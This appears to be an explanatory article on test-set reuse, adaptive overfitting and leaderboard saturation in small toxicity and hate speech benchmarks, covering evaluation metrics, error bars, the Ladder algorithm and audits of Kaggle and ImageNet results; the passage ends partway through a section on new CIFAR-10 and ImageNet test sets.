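# Test Overfitting and Leaderboard Saturation on Small Toxicity and Hate Speech Benchmarks

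## What a score on a fixed test set measures

Toxicity detection and hate speech detection are natural language processing tasks in which a program labels posts and comments as harmful or harmless, so that a platform can hide the harmful ones, delete them or send them to a moderator. Platforms want such programs because keyword filters catch swearing but miss hate that uses polite words, and human moderators cannot keep up with the volume.

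*Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) defines hate speech as speech that attacks a group or one of its members, or promotes hate towards them, because of an aspect of identity such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. Offensive language is a wider category that includes all kinds of rudeness and profanity. Toxicity is a looser label still. The Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, released in 2018 have separate labels for toxic, severely toxic and obscene comments, threats, insults and "identity hate". A classifier may therefore have to detect quite different things in two datasets with similar names.

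For nearly all these classifiers, people label a few thousand posts, and a learning algorithm looks for patterns that predict the labels. A classifier could do well on the posts it learned from by memorising them, so researchers hold some labelled posts back and score the finished classifier on those. The held-back posts are called the test set, or holdout. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) gives two thirds for training and one third for testing as a typical split.

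Besides the training and test sets, a third part of the data is needed, called the validation set. Every learning algorithm has settings that it does not learn for itself, such as how long to train, and somebody has to choose them by trying several and comparing the results. If that person compares them on the test set, the test posts influence the classifier and no longer stand for unseen data. The validation set exists for these comparisons, and the test set is used only once, at the end.

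Hate speech datasets are small. Zhang and Luo (2018), in *Hate Speech Detection*, gathered seven public Twitter datasets that ranged from 2,435 to 24,783 tweets, with 5.8 to 31.6 percent of the tweets hateful. A researcher who sets aside a fifth of the smallest one has 487 test tweets, about 83 of them hateful. The hateful share of all Twitter posts is lower still. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, put it below 3 percent, which makes labelling a random sample very wasteful. Dataset builders have often searched for known hate words instead and labelled the results.

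A leaderboard ranks systems by their score on one test set. Some leaderboards have a website, but *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes how a ranking can form without one. After a paper introduces a dataset, a few early or influential papers use it, and reviewers soon start to complain that a new method "was not evaluated on X" or does not beat the best result on it. Authors learn to include the dataset, and each results table lists the new score beside the earlier ones. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes beating the best published score as the main justification for a new algorithm in machine learning. On many benchmarks, competitors also have the test labels on their own computers, as Dehghani and colleagues note, so only self-restraint keeps them from looking at the test set more than once.

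### Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and AUC

Suppose that a classifier reads 1,000 test posts, of which human raters called 100 hateful.

| | Hateful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags the post | 60 | 110 | 170 |
| Classifier lets it pass | 40 | 790 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of correct decisions, which here is (60 + 790) / 1,000, or 85 percent. A program that flags nothing would score higher, at 90 percent.

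Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful, here 60 / 170 or 0.35. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier catches, here 60 / 100 or 0.60. Low precision gives moderators many false alarms to review, and low recall leaves abuse up for users to see. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which stays low unless both are fairly high. It is 0.44 for the hateful class and 0.91 for the harmless class.

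Macro F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes with equal weight, which gives (0.44 + 0.91) / 2, or 0.68. The program that flags nothing gets 0.47, so macro F1 ranks it lower, as it should. Micro F1 pools all the decisions before computing the score. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) shows that micro F1 equals accuracy when each post gets exactly one label, so it hides failure on the rare class. Zhang and Luo found that most hate speech studies reported micro averages, and that in one of them the best F1 for detecting sexism was 47 points below the micro F1 for the whole dataset.

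Even "macro F1" is ambiguous. Some papers average precision and recall over the classes and then take the harmonic mean. On the table above, this method gives 0.69 instead of 0.68, a difference of 1.4 points before rounding. Opitz reports that the two versions can differ by up to 50 points in extreme cases. Both also depend on the mix of posts, since precision falls as hate becomes rarer even if the classifier's error rates on each kind of post stay the same.

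All these figures assume a fixed cut-off. Most classifiers give each post a score, and someone decides how high it must be before the system flags the post. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't use a cut-off. It is the probability that a random toxic post scores higher than a random harmless one. If two toxic posts score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, five of the six toxic-harmless pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average.

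### Why a score may not carry over

Whichever metric a paper uses, the reader wants to know how the classifier will do on posts nobody has labelled yet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, offer a useful way to take a disappointing answer apart. They built new test sets for two image benchmarks and split the change in error into three terms:

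$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

L is an error rate, S is the old test set, and D is the full population of examples it was drawn from. S′ and D′ are their new counterparts. The first term measures how much lower the classifier's error is on S than on D. The second is the difference in error between D and D′, and the third is the random variation from sampling S′. This decomposition covers six separate causes, and people often call all of them "overfitting".

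Adaptive overfitting belongs to the first term. A team changes its toxicity filter, looks at the test score, keeps the change if the score went up, and after two hundred rounds has a filter that suits those particular posts. Researchers can test for this with a fresh test set from the same source, collected and labelled the same way, and preferably many systems to run on it. Recht and colleagues point out that nobody can separate the first term from the second using a single system. A long series of systems provides more evidence, because if the later ones owe their lead to tuning on the test set, the lead shrinks or disappears on fresh posts.

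Data leakage also inflates the first term, but it is an error of method that can occur even if the researcher never looks at a test score. For example, because hateful posts are scarce, a researcher might duplicate them to balance the classes before splitting the data, which puts copies of the same post in both the training and test sets. Yin and Zubiaga describe this mistake in a classifier that had been considered state of the art. Checking the code will reveal the error, and rerunning the experiment with the split done first will show how much it raised the score.

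Contamination is harder to audit because developers seldom publish their training data. A language model may have been trained on a public repository of labelled test tweets, and the moderation team that later scores it on those tweets would have no way of knowing. The usual experiment is an indirect one that compares the model's score on posts that were online before its training data ends with its score on posts from afterwards. The two sets of posts have to be of the same kind and difficulty, or a difference in scores could come from the posts rather than from contamination.

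A score can also reflect dataset artifacts, which are features that predict the label only because of how someone collected the data. In the Twitter dataset that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016, one user wrote 96 percent of the racist tweets, according to Rahman and colleagues, so a classifier can do well by learning that user's habits. A fresh sample from the same source would contain the same artifact, so it would not reveal the problem. Researchers have to break the link between the artifact and the label, for instance by putting all of each author's tweets in either the training set or the test set, and see how far the score falls.

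Under distribution shift, the classifier may have learned a pattern that held in its training data but no longer holds, or does not hold on another platform. Yin and Zubiaga mention hateful users who turned ordinary words such as "Skype" and "Google" into code for ethnic groups. A filter trained on posts that predate the code has seen no examples of this use. To measure shift, one scores the classifier on later posts, or on posts from elsewhere, and has raters label them under the old instructions so that the definition of hate stays the same. A cross-dataset test, which trains on one published dataset and scores on another, usually changes the topic, the search words and the definition of hate together, so a large drop in score does not by itself show which change caused it.

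Chance can affect scores even when everyone has done everything right. If two filters are equally good, one may score higher because the test posts happen to suit it, and a platform may buy that one. On a second sample from the same source, that filter would on average lose its lead. One can work out the size of this effect in advance, which isn't possible for the other five causes.

### How large chance errors are

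Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, asks readers to imagine the test items as random draws from an endless supply of similar items. If a system would get a share p of that supply right, its score on n independent items varies from one draw to the next with a standard deviation, called the standard error, of

$$SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$$

The standard error of an 85 percent accuracy score on 1,000 posts is the square root of 0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000, which is about 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, giving a margin of about 2.2 points. Halving that margin takes four times as many posts.

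The figures for the hateful class are much less certain, because recall depends only on the 100 hateful posts among the 1,000. A recall of 0.60 on 100 posts has a standard error of 4.9 points and an interval from roughly 50 to 70 percent. Macro F1 is also subject to much of this uncertainty, because half of it comes from that small class. Its standard error has no equally simple formula, so it is usually estimated with the bootstrap, which involves drawing 1,000 posts from the test set with replacement, recomputing the score, and repeating this many times to see how widely the results vary.

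Both assumptions behind the formula can fail on moderation data. The first is that n is reasonably large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such intervals are too narrow below a few hundred items, and the example above has only 83 hateful tweets. The formula also assumes that items are independent. Miller gives the example of a reading test whose 9,622 questions are based on 588 passages, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Tweets from the same author or the same argument are likely to cluster in much the same way.

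A leaderboard shows the highest of many scores, which is a biased measure. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, illustrate this with a contest to predict 20 tosses of a fair coin. A single guesser has a 0.02 percent chance of getting at least 18 right. Among 1,000 independent guessers, the chance that at least one does so is 18 percent, and that person would appear able to predict coin tosses.

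In a more realistic case, 50 teams each submit one system to the 1,000-post test set, and every system has a true accuracy of 85 percent. The largest of 50 independent draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. One standard deviation here is 1.13 points, so the expected winning score is about 87.5 percent, 2.5 points too high. This happens even if no team tuned on the test posts or made a mistake, and the winning system's accuracy on new posts will average 85 percent.

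In practice the systems' errors overlap, because teams train on the same data and start from the same language models. Shared luck raises or lowers all the scores together, so it doesn't help any one system win. If ρ is the correlation between any two systems' results, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Møllersen and Holsbø use a correlation of 0.36, measured on image classifiers, which would reduce the 2.5 points to 2.0. In their simulation of 1,000 systems with 90 percent accuracy and 3,000 test items, the expected best score is 91.7 with independent errors and 91.4 with correlated ones. The bias is smaller still when systems differ in quality, because the weak ones have little chance of winning by luck.

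When positive examples are rare, the best score on a test set overstates true performance by more. Møllersen and Holsbø simulated 1,000 equally good classifiers, each with a true AUC of 0.90, on 3,000 items of which only 51 were positive. The best AUC averaged 0.956, and this excess of 0.056 is more than three times the excess for accuracy. Many hate speech test sets have a positive class that is about as small or not much larger.

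The effect also hides real progress. In the 3,000-item simulation, Møllersen and Holsbø add a new system whose true accuracy is about 91.1 percent, high enough to count as significantly better than any one of the 1,000 others. It has only a 10 percent chance of reaching the top score that those weaker systems are expected to produce by luck.

### Comparing two systems on the same posts

Suppose system A scores 85 percent and system B 87 percent on the same 1,000 posts. The simple method treats the two scores as if they came from separate samples and combines their standard errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). The combined standard error is 1.55 points, so B's lead is 2 points plus or minus 3, and B might well be the worse system.

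This discards information, because A and B were tested on the same posts and neither could have had an easier set. Posts that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference between their scores, so only posts that exactly one system gets right can distinguish them. Suppose there are 60 such posts, with B right on 40 and A right on 20. If the systems were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that is right on any of these posts, and a split at least this uneven would occur less than 2% of the time. The paired standard error is 0.77 points, and B's lead is 2 points plus or minus 1.5. B is very probably better, at least on posts of this kind.

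The same two scores can also come from a much less convincing result. If the systems differ on 200 posts, and B is right on 110 of them and A on 90, the margin of error widens to 2.8 points and B's lead is weak evidence that it is the better system. Readers need the post-by-post predictions to tell which case applies, so they cannot run the test from a table of published scores. Miller's general formula subtracts 2 × SE_A × SE_B × (the correlation between the two systems' results) under the square root, so a paired test can detect smaller differences when the two systems are more alike.

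How much pairing helps depends on the systems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of language models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50 percent need to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test, and by 8 in a paired one. By the same rule of thumb, two systems that score about 85 percent on 1,000 posts need to differ by roughly 2.2 points in a paired test. A language model may also answer the same question differently on a second run, which adds noise. Averaging over repeated runs cut the necessary gap on HumanEval to between 2 and 4 points.

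Testing of this kind is still far from routine. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes the dominant practice in language model evaluation as reporting one accuracy per model and declaring the higher one better. Without tests, nobody can tell whether a benchmark still separates its leading systems. A benchmark that no longer does so is saturated if their scores are near the highest level observed, and has stagnated if there is plenty of room above them. A saturation index is meant to express saturation as a number.

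A paired test does not remove the best-of-many effect either. Fifty systems make 1,225 pairs, and if all fifty are equally good, about 61 of those pairs will still differ significantly at the usual 5 percent level.

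## How repeated use of one test set can produce false gains

When a team keeps a change to its filter because the test score went up, the filter comes to depend on the test posts, even if nobody on the team has read them. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) points out that this breaks the assumption behind holdout testing that the model is independent of the data used to score it. Adaptive data analysis is the study of what goes wrong in such cases and how to prevent it.

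### Why secret labels do not restore the guarantee

The usual guarantee applies to k classifiers that somebody fixed before drawing the test posts. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, derive it from two standard results. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one classifier's score is off by more than ε, and the union bound adds up these chances over all k classifiers:

$$P(\text{any of the } k \text{ scores is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

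For a test set of 1,000 posts, this inequality puts every score within 4.3 points of the true accuracy for one classifier, 7.0 points for 400 and 9.4 points for a million, with 95 percent confidence. The 4.3-point figure is larger than the 2.2 points calculated earlier because the inequality has to hold for any accuracy and any test size. Adding classifiers widens the margin slowly, because it grows only with the square root of log k, where k is the number of classifiers.

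When later classifiers depend on earlier scores, the calculation has to cover every classifier the team might have built. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) counts these classifiers. A score on n posts can take n + 1 values, so a team that always reacts to a given score in the same way could submit any of (n + 1)^(k−1) classifiers in round k. With 1,000 posts, that is about a million possible classifiers by the third round. Three adaptive submissions get the same 9.4-point guarantee as a million classifiers fixed in advance. By the 400th submission, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the possible error grows with √(k/n) for adaptive submissions, compared with √(log k / n) for fixed ones.

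Hiding the test labels does not prevent overfitting, because every score reveals some information about them. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, a puzzle-solving contest for AI systems. By 2024 the contest's organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. Tuning on the test set is common, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026).

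### A majority vote of coin tosses

Blum and Hardt show that scores can go wrong by constructing a case in which the contestant knows nothing about the task. The lack of a guarantee alone does not prove this.

Take a test set of 1,000 posts with two possible labels. The contestant tosses a coin for each post and submits the resulting 1,000 labels, then does this again many times. The scores vary around 50 percent with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Whenever a labelling scores below 50 percent, the contestant swaps all its labels, which turns a score of 48 into 52. After the swaps, the labellings score 51.3 percent on average. (Blum and Hardt discard the below-half labellings. Swapping them makes use of those too, and this is how Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, describe the method.)

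The contestant then gives each post the label that most of the labellings gave it. On any one post, each vote has a 51.3 percent chance of being right, which is a tiny edge, but a majority vote amplifies tiny edges. Among k votes, the expected number of right ones exceeds half by about 0.4k/√n, and the standard deviation of that number is 0.5√k. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{expected test score} \approx \Phi\!\left(0.8\sqrt{k/n}\right)$$

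where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With 400 submissions on 1,000 posts, the expected score is Φ(0.51), or about 69 percent. On any other posts the votes are still coin tosses, so the true accuracy is still 50 percent.

| Submissions | 500 test posts | 1,000 test posts | 10,000 test posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 57% | 55% | 52% |
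| 100 | 64% | 60% | 53% |
| 400 | 76% | 69% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 87% | 79% | 60% |

Picking the best of the 400 random labellings would give about 54.7 percent. This best-of-many effect accounts for less than a quarter of the false gain. The rest comes from using the scores to build a new submission.

Blum and Hardt simulated the method on 12,000 labels, of which a hidden 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. The final vote scored far better than chance on those 4,000 and about 50 percent on the other 8,000, and the contestant did not need to know which labels counted. Rounding the scores is a weak defence because the method works as long as they are accurate to within about 1/√n, where n is the number of labels scored. For 1,000 posts that is 3.2 percentage points, so the method would still work on a leaderboard that showed only whole percentages.

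Real teams start with filters that do better than chance. Feldman and colleagues suggest reading n as the number of posts that are hard to classify. Suppose a filter is right on 700 of the 1,000 posts and no better than chance on the other 300, so its overall accuracy is 85 percent. A contestant who keeps the filter's answers on the 700 and applies the method to the 300 gets about 68 percent of the 300 right after 100 submissions. The test score rises from 85 to 90 percent, while accuracy on new posts remains at 85 percent.

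If the leaderboard shows exact scores, the contestant can use an even simpler method, which is to change one label at a time and check whether the score goes up or down. This recovers all 1,000 labels in about 1,000 submissions. After 100 submissions it reaches only 55 percent, compared with 60 percent for the majority vote, but it catches up by 400.

A team can do something similar without meaning to. Mania and colleagues note that the majority vote resembles the common practice of combining selected models. Hardt gives an older example, Freedman's paradox, in which an analyst picks the foods that correlate with blood pressure in a sample and then fits a model to them on the same sample. The model looks good on the standard significance test because the test doesn't account for the selection. A moderation team that tries 400 word lists, keeps those that raised the test score and merges them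 into one filter does much the same thing.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose the Ladder, a leaderboard algorithm that reveals less about the test set. The organiser chooses a step, for example 5 points. If a new submission beats the best score so far by more than the step, the leaderboard publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it shows the old best score.

The Ladder works because few submissions can set a record. With steps of 5 points, a score can climb from 0 to 100 at most about 20 times, however many submissions there are. A list of the record-setting submissions and their scores therefore contains everything the leaderboard has revealed. For 400 submissions, Blum and Hardt's counting argument shows that this list needs at most about 330 bits, compared with nearly 4,000 bits for a leaderboard that publishes every exact score. Another 400 submissions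 add 22 bits to the first total and nearly 4,000 to the second. The union bound has to cover one classifier for each possible history, and b bits allow 2^b histories, so the number of test posts needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to b, which under the Ladder grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

An organiser who wants to score every submission can get more safe uses from a test set by adding carefully chosen noise to the scores. Hardt reports that the number of safe uses of such a "reusable holdout" grows roughly as the square of its size, so the size needed for k submissions grows with √k. If submissions increase a hundredfold, publishing exact scores requires about 100 times as many test posts in the worst case, while publishing noisy scores requires about ten times as many. The Ladder requires only a fixed number of extra posts for the same increase, but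 it guarantees only that the best score so far is accurate and gives no feedback on submissions that don't set a record.

The Ladder's proven guarantee is still weak for a small test set. Its worst-case error bound shrinks with the cube root of n, the number of test posts. For 400 submissions on 1,000 posts, the bound is more than 30 points even with the best step size. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) adds noise and improves the rate from roughly n^(−1/3) to n^(−2/5), which is still slow.

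The Ladder performed much better under attack than the bound. Blum and Hardt ran the majority-vote method against a version that sets its own step size. This version accepts a new record only if a paired test shows that it beats the last by at least one standard error. The final score was no further from true performance than the score of the luckiest of k random labellings would be. Records become harder to set as the best score rises, so 400 random labellings produce only six or seven of them, too few for a majority vote to inflate the score much. On real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the Ladder gave almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard.

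In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) found an attack that beats the Ladder when the test set is small. They simulated 120 cases, split about equally into training, leaderboard and final sets, with 1,000 features and shuffled outcomes, so no feature had predictive value. The attacker submits a model for each feature in turn and notes which one caused the last improvement on the leaderboard. The next round combines that feature with each of the others, and later rounds add more features in the same way. After ten rounds, or roughly 10,000 submissions, the leaderboard error had fallen to about 0.4, while the expected error on the final set was still about 1, the error from always predicting the average.

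The attack requires unlimited submissions, and most moderation test sets have more than the roughly 40 cases on that leaderboard. But many contain not much more than 40 hateful posts, and the scores for the hateful class depend on those posts. Chaibub Neto and colleagues suggest publishing the average score over bootstrap resamples instead of the actual score. The average was more robust in their experiments. They also extend the Ladder to metrics that are not simple averages over test items. Moderation rankings would need this extension because macro F1 is one of those metrics.

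### Why ordinary practice may do less harm

Audits of ImageNet and of Kaggle contests found little adaptive overfitting, even though most benchmarks publish exact scores and nobody runs the Ladder. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and Mania and colleagues expect the full answer to combine them. Not all of these explanations apply to a small moderation set with two classes.

Blum and Hardt's own explanation is that researchers behave like the Ladder. If they use the test set only to check whether a new system clearly beats the previous best, they learn about as little from it as they would from the Ladder. Whether moderation researchers do this depends on their self-restraint. When two systems score near 85 percent on 1,000 posts, a paired test can separate them only if they differ by at least about 2.2 points, so a team that ignored smaller gains would be fairly safe. A team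 that keeps every gain of 0.3 points is responding to a net change of three posts. Under the pressure to beat the best published result, which Dehghani and colleagues describe, researchers benefit from small gains as well as large ones.

Mania and colleagues point to the similarity of the models. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that, on average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images. If their errors were independent, the figure would be 62 percent. Similar models tend to be lucky or unlucky on the same test images, which limits false gains here, as it does when one picks the best of many models. Models from automatic searches on CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, also agreed more often than they would by chance. Twenty random configurations from one search had an average accuracy of 96.8 percent and agreed 97.5 percent of the time.

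Similarity between models probably helps with moderation classifiers too, as many of them start from the same language models and train on the same posts. Mania and colleagues leave open whether the pattern extends beyond image classification. The small size of the test sets is a bigger problem. With ImageNet's 50,000 test images, the standard bound allows 257,397 fixed models to be scored to within one percentage point, and similarity raises that number about fourfold. With 1,000 posts, the measured accuracy of a single classifier that is truly 85 percent accurate has more than a one in three chance of being off by more than a point. Even with a tolerance of three points, the standard bound covers only about six classifiers. A fourfold increase would raise that to about 24, still far fewer than an ordinary search over settings will try.

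The number of classes matters because random guesses among many labels reveal less. On 1,000 posts with two labels, the score of a random labelling varies by 1.6 points, but with 100 equally likely labels it varies by only 0.3, so there is less luck to amplify. Feldman and colleagues proved an upper limit on the false gain for m classes, and Acharya and Suresh (2019), in *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, showed that an efficient attack can reach it. Apart from logarithmic factors, the largest possible gain is

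$$\max\left\{\sqrt{k/(mn)},\; k/n\right\}$$

When submissions are few compared with n/m, the number of test examples divided by the number of classes, ten classes require five times as many submissions as two classes for the same gain. Acharya and Suresh's attack fixes all but its last submission in advance and uses the scores only to build that last one, so reacting to each score along the way brings no further advantage in the worst case.

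Feldman and colleagues also attacked ImageNet, starting from a model with 75.1 percent accuracy. Using the model's probabilities for all 1,000 classes, they gained 0.42 points after 5,200 queries. Restricting the attack to the 10,000 images on which the model was least confident raised the gain to 1.44 points. When they also considered only the model's two most probable labels for each image, the gain rose to 3.0 points. Reducing the problem to two labels made ImageNet easier to overfit, and a binary hate speech test already has only two labels.

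Having two classes also makes ordinary error analysis riskier. A researcher who sees which posts the classifier got wrong can work out the correct label of every post in the test set. With 100 classes, each misclassified post would still have 99 possible labels.

Another explanation is that real models are simple to describe. Arora and Zhang proposed this idea in 2021, according to *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), which tests a compression account of this kind on AI agents that do machine learning research. They imagine explaining a model to a referee who knows the field but has seen nothing that could have leaked from the test set. If the explanation is short, the model cannot have absorbed much from the test posts. This protection also depends on n. By the union bound, a 100-bit description, about a dozen characters of text, limits the error to 2.7 points on 50,000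 items but only to 19 points on 1,000.

A small binary moderation set gets no protection from the number of classes. Model similarity probably gives it some, but too little to make up for its size, so it relies mostly on researchers ignoring small gains. This doesn't show that any particular benchmark has been overfit, but evidence from large image benchmarks is a poor reason to assume that it hasn't.

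### When a benchmark reports many scores

The Ladder and the idea that researchers imitate it depend on the assumption that there is one best system. Moderation papers often report precision, recall and F1 for each class, and developers of guard models, which screen the prompts and answers of AI systems, report results on many benchmarks. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) ask what happens when users choose how to weight the criteria, so that different systems come first for different users.

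In a moderation version of one of their examples, three filters have error rates of 10, 40 and 90 percent on racist posts, and 90, 40 and 10 percent on sexist ones. If both kinds of post count equally, the second filter beats the first, with an average error rate of 40 percent against 50. If only sexist posts count, the third beats the second, with 10 percent against 40. Each filter was the best so far under some weighting when it arrived, so a leaderboard that serves every weighting has to reveal something about all three. On a single scale, only a limited number of systems can clearly improve on the previous best, but the number that can each become the best under some weighting grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

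Allouah and Duchi prove that, for any fixed number of criteria, the necessary test set size still grows with log k, where k is the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k, the size grows with √k, as it does when the organiser has to answer every submission accurately. This happens even if the organiser publishes only the name of the approximate winner. Allowing fewer comparisons helps: if users may look at one criterion at a time but not at weighted averages, the number of possible records grows only in proportion to the number of criteria, and the test set size grows with √k only once there are about as many criteria as submissions.

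They then attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. The attacker took two language models that tended to fail on different prompts and built thousands of "routers", each of which assigned each prompt at random to one of the two models, much as the coin-tossing contestant chose between two labels. Under single-score feedback, the leaderboard published a router's overall score only if it set a new record. Under multi-criteria feedback, it published a router's scores on all the criteria unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The attacker then combined the most promising routers by majority vote. A "false winner" is a final router that ranks first against the genuine models on the reused half of the items but not on held-out items.

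| Benchmark | False winners, many criteria | False winners, single score | Score gap, many criteria | Score gap, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% | 6.4 points | 3.9 points |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% | 10.5 points | 7.2 points |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% | 11.9 points | 3.5 points |
| Average | 95.2% | 48.5% | 8.4 points | 4.1 points |

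Each of the 250 trials has a largest difference between the best published score and the best score on held-out items. The score gap is the 90th percentile of those differences. No final router ranked first on the held-out items in any trial, so every first-place result on the reused items was false.

Even single-score feedback produced false winners in almost half of the trials, but this version counted any improvement as a record, however small, so the result is weak evidence against the Ladder. When Allouah and Duchi required a margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners fell from 56.0 to 8.4 percent. With many criteria, the rate was still 66.8 percent at the same margin. Larger margins reduced the rate further but hid some real improvements.

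The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. Each submission was a random router between two models chosen for the attack. Hardly any research group works this way, and Allouah and Duchi say that ordinary development may seldom encounter this weakness. They write that testing this would require tracing which comparisons guided the development of later models and checking whether the gains persist on fresh data.

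## Audits of test-set reuse: Kaggle, ImageNet and deliberate tuning

In the worst cases considered by the theory of test-set reuse, contestants build their submissions from random guesses. To measure how much ordinary contestants gain from reusing a test set, researchers need a second set from the same source that nobody has tuned on. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, produces one in almost every contest.

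### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle randomly divides the test set into a public and a private part, then gives contestants all the items without the labels and without saying which part each item belongs to. Each submission immediately gets a public score, which is used for the leaderboard during the contest. Kaggle releases the private scores at the end, and these decide the winner. Because a random split gives both parts the same kinds of items, distribution shift cannot explain a difference between the two scores. A much higher public score is therefore due to adaptive overfitting or chance.

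Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. They looked most closely at the 34 contests that used accuracy as the metric, and plotted every submission's private score against its public score. In 33 of the 34, the two scores rose together almost one for one. If contestants had mostly been overfitting, the private scores would have levelled off while the public ones kept rising.

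They then looked only at the top tenth of submissions by public score, where tuning should matter most. Two of the four contests with the most submissions showed a gap of about one point between public and private scores. In the speech recognition contest, the private scores were higher, which overfitting cannot explain. In the contest on predicting insurance purchases, the public scores were higher. That test set had almost 200,000 items, so a one-point gap is about four standard errors and probably not just chance.

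Finally, they calculated how often a random split would produce a gap at least as large as each submission's. Without overfitting, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. In most of the four contests, small values were too common, most of all among the top tenth of submissions and least among each team's first attempts. Adaptive overfitting would produce this order. But the calculation treats submissions as independent, and many contestants use the same software, so their gaps are correlated. On a very large test set, even a trivial gap also counts as significant. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that some mild overfitting may have occurred, typically worth less than one point of accuracy.

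The average gap between public and private accuracy was more than two points in only five of the 34 contests. Roelofs and colleagues traced each of these to a flaw in the contest:

| Contest | Public items | Private items | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot floor surfaces | 852 | 853 | Split not random |
| Brain recordings | 1,745 | 2,313 | Seven people, split not random |
| Review sentiment | 400 | 100 | Small test set |
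| Korean machine learning contest | 209 | 209 | Small test set |
| Text or no text in images | 90 | 210 | Small test set |

In the robot contest, the organisers cut long sensor recordings into short pieces and divided them between the two parts. Some floors sloped, so the orientation readings revealed where the robot was. Tweets from one author or one argument could cause a similar problem in a moderation contest if they were split the same way.

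These flawed contests are the relevant ones for anyone with a small moderation benchmark. Seven or eight of the accuracy contests had fewer than 2,000 test items in total, and four of those appear in the table, along with only one of the larger contests. The count is uncertain because the paper gives two sizes for a contest on predicting votes, with 249,344 public items in the main text and 696 in the appendix. That contest had 35,247 submissions, more than any other accuracy contest, and no visible gap even among the top tenth. If the smaller figure is right, the contest is good evidence that a small test set can be reused heavily without visible overfitting.

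The gaps in the small contests don't prove overfitting either. With 209 items in each part and accuracy near 85 percent, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 3.5 points. Averaging over thousands of submissions removes little of this noise, because they are all scored on the same split and tend to get the same items wrong. In the review and Korean contests, the gap was also smaller among the very best submissions, where overfitting should have made it larger.

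A moderation test set of 1,000 posts, split in half, would give a standard error of 2.3 points, so an audit of this kind would usually miss a false gain of one or two points. That is often the gap between neighbouring systems in a results table. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting, but want broader evidence before anyone treats this as a rule.

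### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had no private part set aside, so a team at Berkeley and MIT collected new images. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) reported that most models lost between 4 and 10 points on the new images, and that newer models lost less. A year later the same team added ImageNet and more models.

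Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the same larger collection, matched the original mix of search keywords, and had two graduate students replace the paid student labellers. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 images from Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Crowd workers saw grids of 48 candidates and selected those showing a given object, under nearly the same instructions as the original workers.

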